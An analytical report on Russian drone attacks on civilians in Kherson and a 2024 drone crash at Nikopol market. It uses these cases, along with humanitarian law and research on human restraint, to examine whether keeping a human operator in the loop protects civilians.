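# Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson and the limits of human control over weapons

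## Kherson, the drones and the argument for a human operator

Since mid-2024, Russian soldiers have used small drones with live cameras to follow and strike civilians in the southern Ukrainian city of Kherson and nearby towns and villages. Residents and journalists call the practice a "human safari". UN investigators have found that the attacks are war crimes and crimes against humanity.

The attacks are also relevant to the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without a person approving each attack. Many governments, lawyers and campaigners want a rule that keeps a person in charge of decisions to use force, partly because they expect a person to protect civilians better than a machine would. But in Kherson, a soldier watching the victim on a screen usually made the decision to strike.

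### A city on the river front

Russian forces captured Kherson in March 2022, in the first weeks of the full-scale invasion, and held it for eight months. The occupation authorities put up billboards that read "Russia is here forever", according to Meduza's *Hunted in Kherson* (2025). *They are hunting us*, a May 2025 paper by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, reports that Russia declared the whole province annexed on 30 September 2022, in breach of international law, and that a Ukrainian counteroffensive retook the city on 11 November. Russian troops and officials withdrew across the Dnipro River. Russian forces still hold the left bank, a few kilometres to the south, while Ukraine holds the right bank, where the city lies.

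The river makes it hard for either army to advance. *Killzone*, a study by Poberezhnyi, Harary and colleagues for the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, describes the lower Dnipro as a stretch of roughly 400 km, about a third of the front line, with fewer soldiers and heavy weapons than elsewhere. Many civilians have stayed as a result, and many settlements on the Ukrainian side keep 20 to 50 per cent of their pre-war population. In ABC News' *'The basement saved me'* (2026), Oleksandr Tolokonnikov, deputy head of the regional military administration, said that almost 80 per cent of Kherson city's roughly 283,000 residents had left. That leaves about 60,000 people within reach of drones from the other bank.

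Poberezhnyi and colleagues point out that the lack of heavy fighting around Kherson gives drone crews time to plan carefully and check targets more accurately, so haste is a weaker explanation for strikes on civilians there than it would be during an assault. But according to Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025), Ukrainian forces hold positions throughout the city, including in the riverside district of Dniprovskyi and the suburb of Antonivka, where drones have struck civilians most often. A drone operator may therefore see soldiers and civilians in the same streets.

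The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, in *Deadly Drones* (2025), verified 395 civilian deaths and 2,635 injuries from short-range drones across the country between February 2022 and April 2025. The monthly numbers doubled in July 2024 and kept rising. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89 per cent of these casualties, and 62 per cent of those were in Kherson region, where drones killed 179 people and injured 1,481. The remaining 11 per cent occurred in Russian-occupied territory, mostly in and around Horlivka and Donetsk. In June 2026 civilian casualties near the front reached a monthly record of 89 killed and 588 injured across Ukraine, most of them from short-range drones, according to UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026).

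### The drones and what their operators see

A short-range drone is a small remotely piloted aircraft that works within about 30 to 40 km of its launch point. Russian crews in Kherson fly two kinds. A munitions-dropping drone releases an explosive over a target and can return for another flight. A one-way attack drone, also called a suicide or kamikaze drone, explodes when it hits its target. The Commission found that the crews mostly used munitions-dropping drones converted from commercially available civilian models, and used one-way drones only occasionally.

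A one-way drone's video ends with the explosion, whereas the operator of a munitions-dropping drone can keep it overhead, look at the wounded and attack again. The monitoring mission recorded several such second strikes. One injured man in Kharkiv region pretended to be dead so that the operator would not drop another munition on him.

A drone normally has two radio links to its operator, one carrying commands to the aircraft and the other sending the camera's picture back to a screen or goggles. Either can fail alone, leaving the operator able to see but not steer, or to steer but not see. When jamming, terrain or a technical fault causes such a loss of control, the drone may crash or fly on, and it may explode somewhere the operator never intended. Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable that carries both the picture and the commands. Jamming does not affect the cable, and Tolokonnikov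 told ABC News that these drones are increasingly common. The cable gives the operator more reliable control of the weapon, but it also makes jamming, one of the city's main defences, less effective.

The monitoring mission reviewed more than 100 videos from Russian drones in Kherson region, in which moving cars were plainly visible on the operators' screens. Operators scanned large areas and then closed in on the cars, and some appeared to attack the first moving vehicle they found. Footage from 15 September 2024 shows an unarmed pedestrian in civilian clothes, carrying a plastic bag, trying to escape after a munition landed nearby. The Commission examined over 300 videos and reached the same conclusion about what operators could see, adding that most attacks took place in daylight.

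Nearly all of this footage comes from Russian Telegram channels, whose administrators choose what to post. It is good evidence of what operators saw in those attacks, but it cannot show how often the picture was poor or how often an operator saw a civilian and did not attack.

An operator may also see a person clearly and still misjudge who that person is. About two-thirds of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones were men, compared with generally 50 to 55 per cent for other weapons in Kherson region. The monitoring mission suggests that operators may have assumed, without checking, that men were soldiers. Men may also spend more time outdoors and on the roads, where drones hit people, so the figures alone do not prove that operators made this assumption.

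### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military technology sort weapons by the operator's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. If the operator is in the loop, the weapon strikes only after a person has chosen or confirmed the target. If the operator is on the loop, the weapon selects and strikes targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some warships carry guns that can work this way against incoming missiles, because a crew could hardly approve each shot in time. If the operator is out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon once it is active. An "autonomous weapon" is any weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action, even if a person can stop it.

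The operators of the camera drones over Kherson searched the streets themselves, picked out a person or a vehicle, followed it and carried out the strike. They were far more involved than a human in the loop has to be, since that role can consist of spending a few seconds approving a target that software has proposed. If human involvement by itself protected civilians, it should have protected them in Kherson.

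These labels describe a moment of flight better than a model of drone. An operator who loses the video or command link is no longer in the loop, even though the drone is the same. The monitoring mission notes that some one-way drones have no camera and follow a preset route by satellite navigation. A person chose the destination before launch, but nobody sees who is there when the drone arrives. According to Poberezhnyi and colleagues, some fixed-wing drones have guidance systems that keep them heading for a target after the operator has lost contact. An investigator therefore has to establish, for each strike, whether somebody was still watching and steering.

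Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons often use the term "meaningful human control". Definitions vary, but it broadly means that people understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to be held responsible for it.

### The law that binds an operator

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, binds drone operators just as it does pilots and gunners. The main treaty here is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which both Russia and Ukraine are parties.

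The basic rule of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants and to direct their operations only against military objectives, a limit that Article 52(2) repeats for attacks. Article 51(2) prohibits attacks on civilians, as well as acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and staying in a dangerous district does not count as doing so. In Kherson, Russian Telegram channels have marked out a "red zone" in which, according to their posts, anything that moves is a target. Human Rights Watch rejects the idea that such posts are lawful warnings, since civilians in the zone remain fully protected.

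Under Article 50, an operator who is unsure whether a person is a civilian, for example because the picture is blurred, must presume that the person is one and refrain from attacking.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or carry out an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. What is feasible depends on the means available. An operator with live video can often keep checking the target until moments before the strike, and so must do more to comply than a gunner firing at map coordinates, who may have no way to check who is there.

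Article 58 also requires the defending side, as far as feasible, to keep soldiers and military equipment away from populated areas. The monitoring mission saw footage from the Ukrainian side of people in uniform, some of them armed, using unmarked vehicles that looked just like civilian ones. It also had evidence of Russian soldiers using civilian clothes and cars in the occupied part of the region. This makes an operator's judgement harder and puts civilians at risk, but it does not release the attacker from the duty to verify targets.

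An operator who carelessly fails to check a target breaks these rules but does not necessarily commit a crime. An operator who intentionally attacks a civilian commits a war crime under Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. A single attack by one soldier acting alone is enough. Murder becomes a crime against humanity under Article 7(1)(a) when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, the killer knows of that wider attack, and the attack follows the policy of a state or an organisation. Investigators who find crimes against humanity therefore look for whoever made or tolerated the policy.

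### The case for a person in the loop

The argument that a rule requiring human control protects civilians rests on four claims about what a person adds to a weapon.

- A human can tell civilians from combatants. People can read age, clothing, behaviour and setting, and a camera gives them more to read. The monitoring mission accept this "in principle": a better view should help an operator to verify who is a civilian.

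- A human who sees the victim may hold back, out of pity, conscience or fear of punishment. Some residents near the front relied on this and told the monitoring mission of their shock when operators attacked them anyway. On 8 October 2024 a 68-year-old man in Antonivka got out of his car, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands to show that he was unarmed. The operator dropped a munition on him.

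- Superiors can correct an operator. Soldiers work under commanders who can train them, review their strikes and take them off duty. The monitoring mission ask both armies to assess drone operations afterwards as a matter of routine and to revise their tactical guidance in the light of what they find.

- Courts can hold a human responsible. An operator has intentions and can stand trial, and so can a commander who ordered the crime or failed to prevent it. For Poberezhnyi and colleagues, live video and real-time control are strong indications of what an operator intended. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that machines would open a responsibility gap, in which a weapon kills unlawfully and nobody can fairly take the blame.

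All four claims concern what people are able to do. To conclude that human control protects civilians, one must also assume that operators will use their judgement to spare people, or that commanders and courts will make them. Some supporters of a rule on human control treat a human operator as enough to secure lawful use of force, and the attacks in Kherson count heavily against that view. Others hold only that a human operator is necessary, alongside discipline, training and working courts. Crimes by human operators do not refute this more modest position, but they raise the question of how much the operator contributes when those other safeguards are missing.

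## The attack on a cyclist in September 2024

On 28 September 2024, Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, was cycling from Antonivka to an appointment in Kherson when she saw a drone take off from a roof and come after her. It followed her along the main road for nearly 300 metres. When she was less than 100 metres from the Antonivka bridge, it dropped a munition, and fragments hit her in the neck, the left leg and below the ribs. She rode on, bleeding and with flat tyres, to the underpass at the bridge, where Ukrainian soldiers at a checkpoint gave her first aid. Surgeons later operated on her broken leg but could not remove a piece of metal from her neck. By the time Human Rights Watch interviewed her in late November, she had moved to another city.

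Her case directly tests the claim that a person who sees the victim may hold back, because the operator had her on screen for most of a minute and still attacked.

### Two accounts of one attack

Human Rights Watch found two clips of the drone's footage. The first, posted on a Russian military-affiliated Telegram channel on the day of the attack, is a three-second recording of a computer screen showing a still image of a person on a bicycle. A longer clip appeared on another channel on 9 October. The camera points straight down and keeps Pavlenko in view for at least 13 seconds while she swerves on the road. The munition falls about 50 metres before the underpass and explodes a couple of metres to her left. She is still riding when the clip ends a few seconds later. Researchers matched the still image to the longer clip, and Pavlenko confirmed that both showed the attack on her. A press release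 by Human Rights Watch (2025) dates the first clip to the day after the attack, but the full report cites the post itself, which is dated 28 September.

Whoever captioned the first clip presented her as a soldier, writing that Ukrainian soldiers ride bicycles, that "this character was accurately eliminated" and that medical evacuation was "not allowed to approach".

The Commission almost certainly describes the same attack in paragraph 24 of its May 2025 paper, which does not name the victim. The woman in that paragraph was also 23, and she too was cycling from Antonivka towards the centre of Kherson in September 2024, noticed a drone behind her and suffered a leg injury. The caption quoted there, "This individual has been eliminated with precision", reads like another translation of the same Russian sentence, and a statement that rescuers may not approach again follows it. According to the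 Commission, the caption also described her as severely injured "for now", with a smiley face, so the person who wrote it knew that she had survived.

If both cases are the same attack, the two investigations do not independently confirm it, because both rely on Pavlenko's account and the same footage. The footage is stronger evidence than her account, since it comes from her attackers, who had no reason to invent a pursuit of an unarmed woman.

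The two accounts are harder to reconcile on whether soldiers were nearby. The Commission writes that it identified no soldiers or military equipment at the times and places of the attacks it investigated, yet Pavlenko reached a military checkpoint about 50 metres from where the munition fell. On 1 November a Russian channel posted a video of a drone striking what Poberezhnyi and colleagues describe as positions under the Antonivskyi bridge. A drone crew watching this road may well have been looking for soldiers, which would explain why a drone was waiting there. But that would not make a passing cyclist a lawful target, and the operator followed her instead of attacking the checkpoint.

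### Where the operator could have stopped

The operator made at least five decisions: to pay attention to Pavlenko, follow her, treat her as a target, release the munition and, perhaps with others, publish the video.

Pavlenko and other residents told Human Rights Watch that they had seen drones sitting on rooftops, which saves battery power until an operator sends them up. The crew had probably chosen this road in advance and waited for someone to come along it. Taking off to look at a cyclist did not break any rule, and the operator could have landed the drone again after looking.

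The pursuit gave the operator time to decide. A cyclist covers 300 metres in about 72 seconds at 15 km/h and about 43 seconds at 25 km/h, so the published clip shows only part of the chase, possibly less than a third. *Deadly Drones* puts the battery life of short-range drones at around an hour, so the battery need not have forced a quick decision. The operator could have broken off the pursuit at any moment or gone on watching.

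Belkis Wille, an associate director at Human Rights Watch, told Meduza that the operator would have seen a woman in civilian clothes riding slowly along the road and carrying nothing that looked like a weapon. An operator who still suspected that she was a soldier had to presume she was a civilian until something showed otherwise. The operator could have waited to see what happened when she reached the checkpoint, but the underpass would have hidden her from the camera. At 15 km/h, she was about 12 seconds from the underpass when the munition landed. The prospect of losing sight of her explains the timing of the attack better than anything new the operator could have learned about her.

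Dropping a munition on a moving target takes skill. Poberezhnyi and colleagues write that such attacks are rarer than attacks on stationary targets because they are harder, and that crews usually release munitions from 60 to 100 metres. A munition takes roughly four seconds to fall from that height and cannot be called back, but the operator could have spared the cyclist at any time before releasing it. The steady pursuit and the camera pointed straight down indicate that the operator had control of the drone, so an accidental release is very unlikely.

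The clip does not show the operator dropping a second munition. The operator may have chosen to spare her, the drone may have carried only one munition, or the underpass may have hidden her in time.

The last decision was to publish the video, and someone else may have made it. Someone with access to the recording made the first clip by filming a screen within hours of the attack. Poberezhnyi and colleagues identify a drone operator as the administrator of the channel that appears to have posted the clip. But he had written in July that he used to serve with the crews then attacking Kherson, so the post does not establish who flew the drone. Withholding the video could not have prevented the attack on Pavlenko, but it would have spared her the public boast and the threat against anyone coming to her aid.

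### How Human Rights Watch studied the attacks

Pavlenko's case opens *Hunted From Above*, a June 2025 report by Human Rights Watch. The researchers interviewed 59 people, most in Kherson in November 2024 and the rest remotely. Thirty-six had survived or witnessed drone attacks. The others included rescue workers, medical staff, municipal workers, officials and local journalists.

The researchers also analysed 83 videos of drone attacks from Russian military-affiliated Telegram channels and 60 videos and photographs taken by witnesses. They compared landmarks with satellite and street-level images, estimated the time of day from shadows and searched for earlier copies of each clip. They called a video "verified" only if they could confirm its place, time and context. The longer clip of the attack on Pavlenko met that standard, but many others received only the lower grade of "analysed".

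From this material, Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 strikes in Antonivka and the neighbouring Dniprovskyi district between June and December 2024 that appeared to target civilians or civilian objects deliberately. For eight of them, researchers could check a witness's account against the drone's video.

The casualty figures come from the executive committee of Kherson's city council, which counted 30 civilians killed and 483 injured by drones in the city between 1 May and 16 December 2024. They cover every drone attack the committee recorded, not just the 45 strikes, and start a month before the period Human Rights Watch studied.

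Press accounts of the Kherson attacks give different numbers of interviews, mainly because they draw on different investigations. The press release also mentions only the 36 survivors and witnesses and leaves out the other 23 people. A later report, which the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) sent to the UN General Assembly in October, covers a much larger area and also examines the expulsion of civilians from occupied territory.

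| Investigation | People interviewed | Videos of attacks or other crimes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, June 2025 | 59, including 36 survivors and witnesses | 83 from Telegram | Antonivka and Dniprovskyi district |
| The Commission, May 2025 | 91 | Over 300, of which 124 geolocated | Kherson city and 16 other localities |
| The Commission, October 2025 | 226 | Over 500, of which 247 geolocated | Drone attacks in three regions, and expulsions from occupied areas |
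| Poberezhnyi and colleagues | 39 survivors and witnesses, and 3 experts | No total given | The lower Dnipro, about 400 km of front |

Nobody should add these numbers together. If Pavlenko is the woman in paragraph 24, she already counts in two of the rows.

The study's methods limit what it can show about restraint. Human Rights Watch chose videos of attacks on people, vehicles, houses and services and did not research attacks on distinct military targets, so its figures cannot show what share of Russian drone strikes hit civilians. Researchers analysed 42 videos of attacks on civilian-type vehicles that their interviewees had not described, but in most of the vehicle videos they could not tell whether civilians or soldiers were using the vehicle. They left two further attacks out of their count because the targets may have been military. In one, a man pulled an assault rifle from a car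 and aimed it at the drone. In the other, a man wore body armour of the colour that Ukrainian soldiers use.

These exclusions make the 45 cases more credible, but they fit poorly with the report's broader statement that the "vast majority" of the videos involved attacks on civilians or civilian objects. The evidence is strongest when a survivor's account matches a video whose place and time are known, as in Pavlenko's case.

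### "Deliberate or reckless"

The press release calls the strikes "apparently deliberate or reckless attacks that constitute war crimes". Wille explained the difference to Meduza. In a deliberate attack, the operator recognises a civilian and attacks anyway. In a reckless one, the operator thinks the person might be a soldier but neither checks nor applies the presumption of civilian status.

Human Rights Watch treats either state of mind as enough for a war crime. Since the Rome Statute requires intent, a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would have a stronger case if the attack was deliberate.

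The difference also matters for the argument about human control. A reckless operator fails to use the human ability to tell civilians from soldiers, while a deliberate one recognises the victim as a civilian and attacks anyway. In the deliberate case, only pity, conscience or fear of punishment could have protected the victim.

Human Rights Watch reasons that strikes on civilians must have been deliberate because a live camera lets operators identify people so precisely. The Commission's October report goes further, stating that the cameras leave "no doubt" about what the attackers knew and intended. This inference does not always hold, since an operator can hit the person on the screen precisely and still have misjudged who it was. On the night of 28 October 2024, for example, a drone with a thermal camera attacked an ambulance crew in Antonivka and killed a doctor, Serhiy Kuchirenko. The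 operator could see a vehicle with at least five people around it, at the spot where an earlier drone had just injured somebody, which should have suggested a rescue. But thermal images show people as silhouettes, so clothing and faces would have been far harder to make out than in Pavlenko's case.

Wille cites the attack on Pavlenko as her example of a deliberate attack, and the evidence supports this. It happened in the open, the pursuit was long and Pavlenko carried no visible weapon. The only contrary evidence is the caption calling her a soldier. Its author is unknown, wrote it after the event and had an obvious motive to justify the attack.

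### Operators who waited

In other attacks, operators used the time they had and what they could see to do more harm. The Commission's May paper describes cases in which they followed a car, waited until it had stopped and the passengers had opened the doors, and then dropped the explosive. The Commission thinks this probably made the blast more lethal.

The operators watched the passengers get out before attacking. They may have waited for the car to stop simply because a parked car is much easier to hit than a moving one, regardless of who is inside. But waiting also gave them time to check who was getting out, as the rules on precautions require.

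In at least one case, longer observation seems to have supplied the reason for the attack. In March 2025 a Russian channel posted a video of a drone striking a man in civilian clothes who was pushing an empty cart. According to the caption, quoted by Poberezhnyi and colleagues, he had repeatedly delivered cargo to the Ukrainian military. If that was true, somebody had watched him closely enough to know his habits. Bringing food to soldiers does not normally count as taking a direct part in the fighting. Carrying ammunition to a firing position might, but only during the delivery, and the man's cart was empty when the drone struck him.

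The killing of a 71-year-old man in Antonivka resembles Pavlenko's case in another way. *Deadly Drones* cites a local official who told UN monitors that a drone attacked the man, a nurse's husband, as he walked down the street. A video then appeared on Telegram with the claim that the drone had killed a Ukrainian soldier. The official said only that the attack happened "about two weeks ago". It may be the death reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Invaders cut short lives of two more civilians in Kherson region*, which quotes the regional governor, Oleksandr Prokudin, on a 71-year-old man fatally wounded in Antonivka one Sunday in early 2025, probably 16 February. But the link is uncertain, because Prokudin attributed that death to "shelling" and blamed a drone for another man's death the same day.

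On 18 November 2024 a channel posted a video of a drone chasing two men who had been talking beside a moped in Antonivka. One ran out of the picture, and the other fell and lay still. The caption called them Ukrainian soldiers, the same label given to the two earlier victims. A Kherson resident later recognised the scene and told Poberezhnyi and colleagues that one of the men was his father, an energy engineer who took food to elderly people near the river. The other man, a local called Vasyl, died on the spot.

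The captions alone don't show whether operators mistake civilians for soldiers or the people who post the videos lie about the victims. If the captions are lies, the people posting them at least recognise that killing a civilian needs an excuse. But the same channels also carry threats against anyone who moves inside the red zone, so the excuse cannot matter much to the people posting.

### The claim that people hold back

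Long before it investigated Kherson, Human Rights Watch had cited human restraint as a reason to oppose autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential report it produced with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argued that compassion acts as a check on the killing of civilians because soldiers, unlike machines, can identify emotionally with the people they might kill. For the same reason, the report warned that a dictator could turn robots on a population that human troops might refuse to shoot.

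The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued that soldiers also kill out of fear, anger and revenge, which a robot would not feel. *Losing Humanity* answered that emotions do not always lead to irrational killing and can also prevent it. The attack on Pavlenko cannot refute this claim, which is about what people are capable of and does not estimate how often compassion prevents killing. But anyone relying on compassion as a safeguard needs to know when it works, and above all whether it works when the operator sees the victim on a screen.

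The best-known experiments on the subject are those of Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man electric shocks of increasing strength, up to 450 volts, whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram varied the distance between them, with 40 volunteers at each distance, and counted how many went all the way to 450 volts:

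- When the victim sat in another room and could be heard only pounding on the wall, 65 per cent did so.
- When they could also hear his protests through the wall, 62.5 per cent did.
- When he sat in the same room, 40 per cent did.
- When they had to press his hand onto a metal plate to deliver the shock, 30 per cent did.

A drone operator is hard to place on this scale. Tetiana Kravchuk, a lawyer from Antonivka, told Human Rights Watch that in October 2024 a drone circled the tree she was hiding behind until it was four metres above her, and then something exploded. The operator may have seen her as closely as the volunteers saw a victim in the same room. But the operator was probably kilometres away, could not be touched and would not have had to face her afterwards. Milgram noticed that many volunteers turned their heads away in trial runs in which they could dimly see the victim through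 glass, but drone operators need to keep looking to aim.

People refused more often when the victim was nearer, which supports the idea that seeing a victim matters. Yet almost a third still obeyed to the end with a hand on the victim's arm. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed fully, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than he ordered. Distance from authority thus seems to have made it easier for people to be kind. A drone operator working alone could likewise miss on purpose, unless a commander was watching the same video or reviewed the recording later.

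Milgram's numbers should not be used to estimate how many drone operators in Kherson would refuse to attack civilians. Some of his volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed his records in 2020 and found that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse. More importantly, Milgram studied people who were under pressure to hurt someone and mostly did not want to. It is not known whether anyone ordered the strike on Pavlenko, and the boastful captions suggest that at least some of those involved enjoyed the attacks.

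A later experiment comes closer to killing by video, though it used insects. In *Technologically facilitated remoteness increases killing behavior* (2017), Abraham Rutchick and colleagues asked people to put ladybirds into a machine that seemed to grind them up but left them unharmed. People who did this through a video link from another room put in more ladybirds than people who stood beside the machine. Killing ladybirds is very different from killing a young woman on a bicycle, but the result is a reason not to assume that a live picture has the same effect as being there.

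### Distress among drone crews

Research on American drone crews shows that people who operate weapons through a screen can still feel distress. A 2014 study by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3 per cent of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. They compared this with 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment. In related surveys, crews named long hours, shift work and understaffing as their main sources of stress, so killing accounts for only part of their distress.

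These figures on distress are a poor measure of restraint, because distress often comes after the strike, and an operator can carry out a killing and later be haunted by it. The findings do offer some comfort to supporters of human control, since people who suffer over what they have seen evidently still see the victims as human.

The American crews' situation also differed from the one in Kherson. They flew large Predator and Reaper aircraft, often from bases in the United States, and might watch one person for days before a strike, while Pavlenko's attacker had about a minute. Poberezhnyi and colleagues put the range of light drones that drop munitions at up to 8 km, so the operator was probably just across the river, within reach of Ukrainian drones and artillery. That position is physically closer to the victim, but it also exposes the operator to the fear and anger that Arkin had in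 mind. It would be unwise to assume that Chappelle's results hold for such pilots in either direction.

The way some channels present the attacks may weaken restraint further. They add music and edit the clips to look like video games. In one video from October 2024, a drone flies at a person in civilian clothes on a balcony, and the editor has covered the person's head with a picture of a pig's head. In a 1975 laboratory study, the psychologist Albert Bandura and colleagues found that people gave stronger shocks to those they had heard described as animals. The clips were edited after the strikes, so the editing cannot have influenced the operators who carried out those strikes, but other crews may have watched the edited clips before their next flights.

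### Refusals leave no video

Defenders of human restraint can fairly object that this evidence leaves out the cases in which operators held back. Every investigation of Kherson starts from attacks, and an operator who sees a civilian and flies on produces no casualty, no witness statement for war crimes investigators and no clip that a Telegram channel would want to post. If operators held back nine times out of ten, the record would look much as it does now.

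On 27 September, the day before the attack, a drone followed Pavlenko while she was walking, and she escaped unharmed. The operator may have decided to let her go, but it is just as possible that she found cover, the drone was unarmed or its battery was running low. Andrii Loukin, a 22-year-old mechanic, had a similar experience in late September. A drone dropped a grenade on him as he cycled home through Antonivka, hovered over him for several minutes while he lay wounded, and then left.

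Other figures suggest that drones follow people far more often than they hit them. Mykola, a rescue worker in Kherson, estimated that drones followed his service's vehicles on about half of their call-outs. The service counted five injured workers and five damaged vehicles in the city between May and December 2024. In an August 2024 post that the Commission cites, Prokudin reported that about 3,300 drone attacks on the region in 30 days had killed seven people and injured 112, or roughly one casualty for every 28 attacks.

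We can't tell from the available numbers how often drone crews showed mercy, because restraint is only one of several possible explanations. Some of those 3,300 attacks were probably aimed at soldiers or equipment, some drones missed, and Ukrainian forces jammed or shot down others. A crew that follows a fire engine without attacking may be waiting to find out where it is going.

Even a high rate of restraint would give residents limited protection, because they encounter drones repeatedly. If each operator who saw a woman had a 90 per cent chance of sparing her, independently of the others, and every attack hit, her chance of getting through ten encounters unharmed would be about 35 per cent (0.9 to the tenth power). The 90 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows that a city under constant surveillance cannot rely on the conscience of most operators and needs something that stops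 the rest.

Better evidence on refusals may exist. Human Rights Watch has called on Russia to make sure its drone units keep flight logs and open them to bodies with the power to investigate attacks. If the logs recorded each release, they would also show how many armed flights followed a person and returned with the munition still attached. They would not show the operator's reason unless someone had asked for it at the time.

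## The drone crash at Nikopol market in December 2024

On the morning of 26 December 2024, a Russian drone crashed into the central market in Nikopol, a city upriver from Kherson, and its munition exploded among the stalls. Eight people were injured, including a woman who lost her left leg. Seven went to hospital, one of them in critical condition, according to Ukrinform's *Drone strike on Nikopol market*.

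Officials called the crash an attack from the start. The State Emergency Service, cited in The Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attack on central Nikopol market injures 8, officials report*, said Russian forces had struck the market, and Ukrinform described the weapon as a kamikaze drone. Poberezhnyi and colleagues, from Truth Hounds, later visited the market and interviewed two of the injured women. They think instead that the operator most likely lost control of the drone, or that it malfunctioned.

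A video of the attack on Anastasia Pavlenko shows somebody following her with a drone. The evidence from Nikopol is a photograph, a blast site and two women's memories of a few seconds, so investigators need a way to tell without footage whether anyone was controlling the drone.

### The case for an accident

One of the women was standing in the aisle between the stalls and saw the drone descend fast. She said the munition and the quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, fell separately, a metre or two apart. A photograph shows the whole frame on the ground, and the researchers established that the munition had exploded about a metre away.

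The crash fits neither of the usual methods of attack. The blast of a one-way drone should have wrecked the frame. A drone that drops munitions normally attacks from a steady position high above the target, and Poberezhnyi and colleagues point out that a fast dive would serve no purpose. The other woman, who was selling from behind a counter, told them that Russian drones often flew over the market on the way to their targets, so this one may have failed on its way somewhere else.

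The reasoning is sensible, but a crew could also have deliberately dived the drone at the market with a badly fixed munition that came loose just before impact. The researchers list unreliable mountings and abrupt manoeuvres among the causes of accidental drops. The attack would then have been deliberate despite the malfunction. A change in the sound of the motors or a late turn might have helped to show which happened, but neither appears in the published account. An accident remains more likely, though not by a wide margin.

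The case also affects how to read casualty figures. Poberezhnyi and colleagues count 17 people killed or injured by drones in the Nikopol district in December 2024, the highest total in the seven months they examined. If that total includes the casualties at the market, almost half of it probably resulted from an accident.

Another strike on a market in Nikopol, on 4 April 2026, killed five people. Hunder (2026) reported in *Five killed by Russian strike on market in frontline Ukrainian city* that the prosecutor general's office called it "yet another war crime" the same day. Ukrinform's *Deadly strike on Nikopol market* reports 28 injured and quotes the regional governor, who argues that the strike was "not accidental" because the market is always crowded on a weekend morning. *Ukraine war situation update* (2026), by the conflict-data organisation ACLED, also treats the strike as deliberate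 and notes that drones hit two passenger buses in the area three days later.

The crowd shows how much harm an operator could expect to do, but not whether anyone was steering. The number of drones would be better evidence, since two are very unlikely to fail over the same market on the same morning, but Ukrinform reports more than one drone and ACLED reports only one. Even if the 2026 strike was deliberate, that would not show whether the 2024 crash was too.

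### How a drone loses its operator

A jammer transmits on the frequencies a drone uses, so the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. Analogue video is cheap and has little delay, but it is easy to jam. Digital video gives a better picture and is harder to intercept, but it costs more. Buildings, trees and hills can also block the signal, often just as the drone drops towards its target. The Dnipro helps Russian crews because its flat surface has no obstacles and nowhere to install fixed jammers. Signal problems are therefore more likely to begin over the towns on the right bank than over the water.

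When the commands stop arriving, the drone switches to "failsafe" settings, which tell it what to do without an operator. According to Poberezhnyi and colleagues, the result depends on the type of drone:

- A radio-controlled one-way drone usually continues on its last course with a steady engine sound. After between five seconds and two minutes it may start to climb. If contact does not return, the motors normally shut down and it falls, so a witness hears the sound stop and then an explosion.
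- If the operator was pushing the control sticks to their limit when the link failed, the drone may dive sharply, grow louder for a moment and start to spin. A drone with a broken motor also rotates as it loses height.
- A fibre-optic drone with a damaged cable most often levels out and flies straight for up to ten minutes before climbing.
- A light munitions-dropping drone, such as the commercial DJI Mavic, either climbs quickly or hovers and drifts with the wind. It sinks slowly once the battery runs low.
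- A fixed-wing drone tends to hold its height and direction until it regains contact or runs out of power, unless it has its own guidance system.

The fast descent at Nikopol looks most like a dive or a fall after the motors had stopped.

Poberezhnyi and colleagues believe that accidents cause only a small part of the damage from drones. There is some reason to doubt this, because Kherson's regional administration said in March 2025 that its electronic defences allowed it to bring down up to 80 per cent of drones, and an armed drone that loses its signal has to land somewhere. But the drones fly mostly over river, fields and half-empty streets, whereas an operator looking for people flies to where they are. Accidents could therefore cause few of the casualties even if many flights end in one.

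An accident can also be unlawful, because Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to choose means and methods that minimize harm to civilians. The researchers argue that the crash may have breached this rule because, with so many armed drones crossing a crowded market, it was "only a matter of time" before one fell. This argument is persuasive if the crew could have flown around the market. It is weaker if it rests only on the number of drones, since every weapon sometimes fails and the law requires only feasible precautions. Nobody can say which other routes the crew could have taken without knowing the drone's target.

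Still, before the loss of control, people had made decisions that affected where the drone might fall, including its route and failsafe settings. A rule that applies only to the moment of the strike would not cover those decisions.

### Signs that somebody was steering

Poberezhnyi and colleagues listed signs that an operator was in control, with help from two drone operators in the Ukrainian armed forces. A sign is useful if an operator has a reason to produce it and a drone on its own rarely would.

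| Sign | Why an operator would do this | What an uncontrolled drone tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering over the target | It steadies the drone for an accurate drop | A light drone may also hover, but it drifts with the wind |
| Descending before a drop | It improves the aim, at the risk of gunfire or a lost signal | It climbs, or sinks slowly on a low battery |
| Pursuing a moving target | It keeps the target within reach | It flies straight, drifts, dives or falls |
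| Accelerating before impact | It helps to set off the detonator and gives the target less time to escape | It keeps a steady speed, or grows louder while climbing away |
| Correcting course at the last moment | The target's exact position may become clear only at close range | It holds its course or tumbles |
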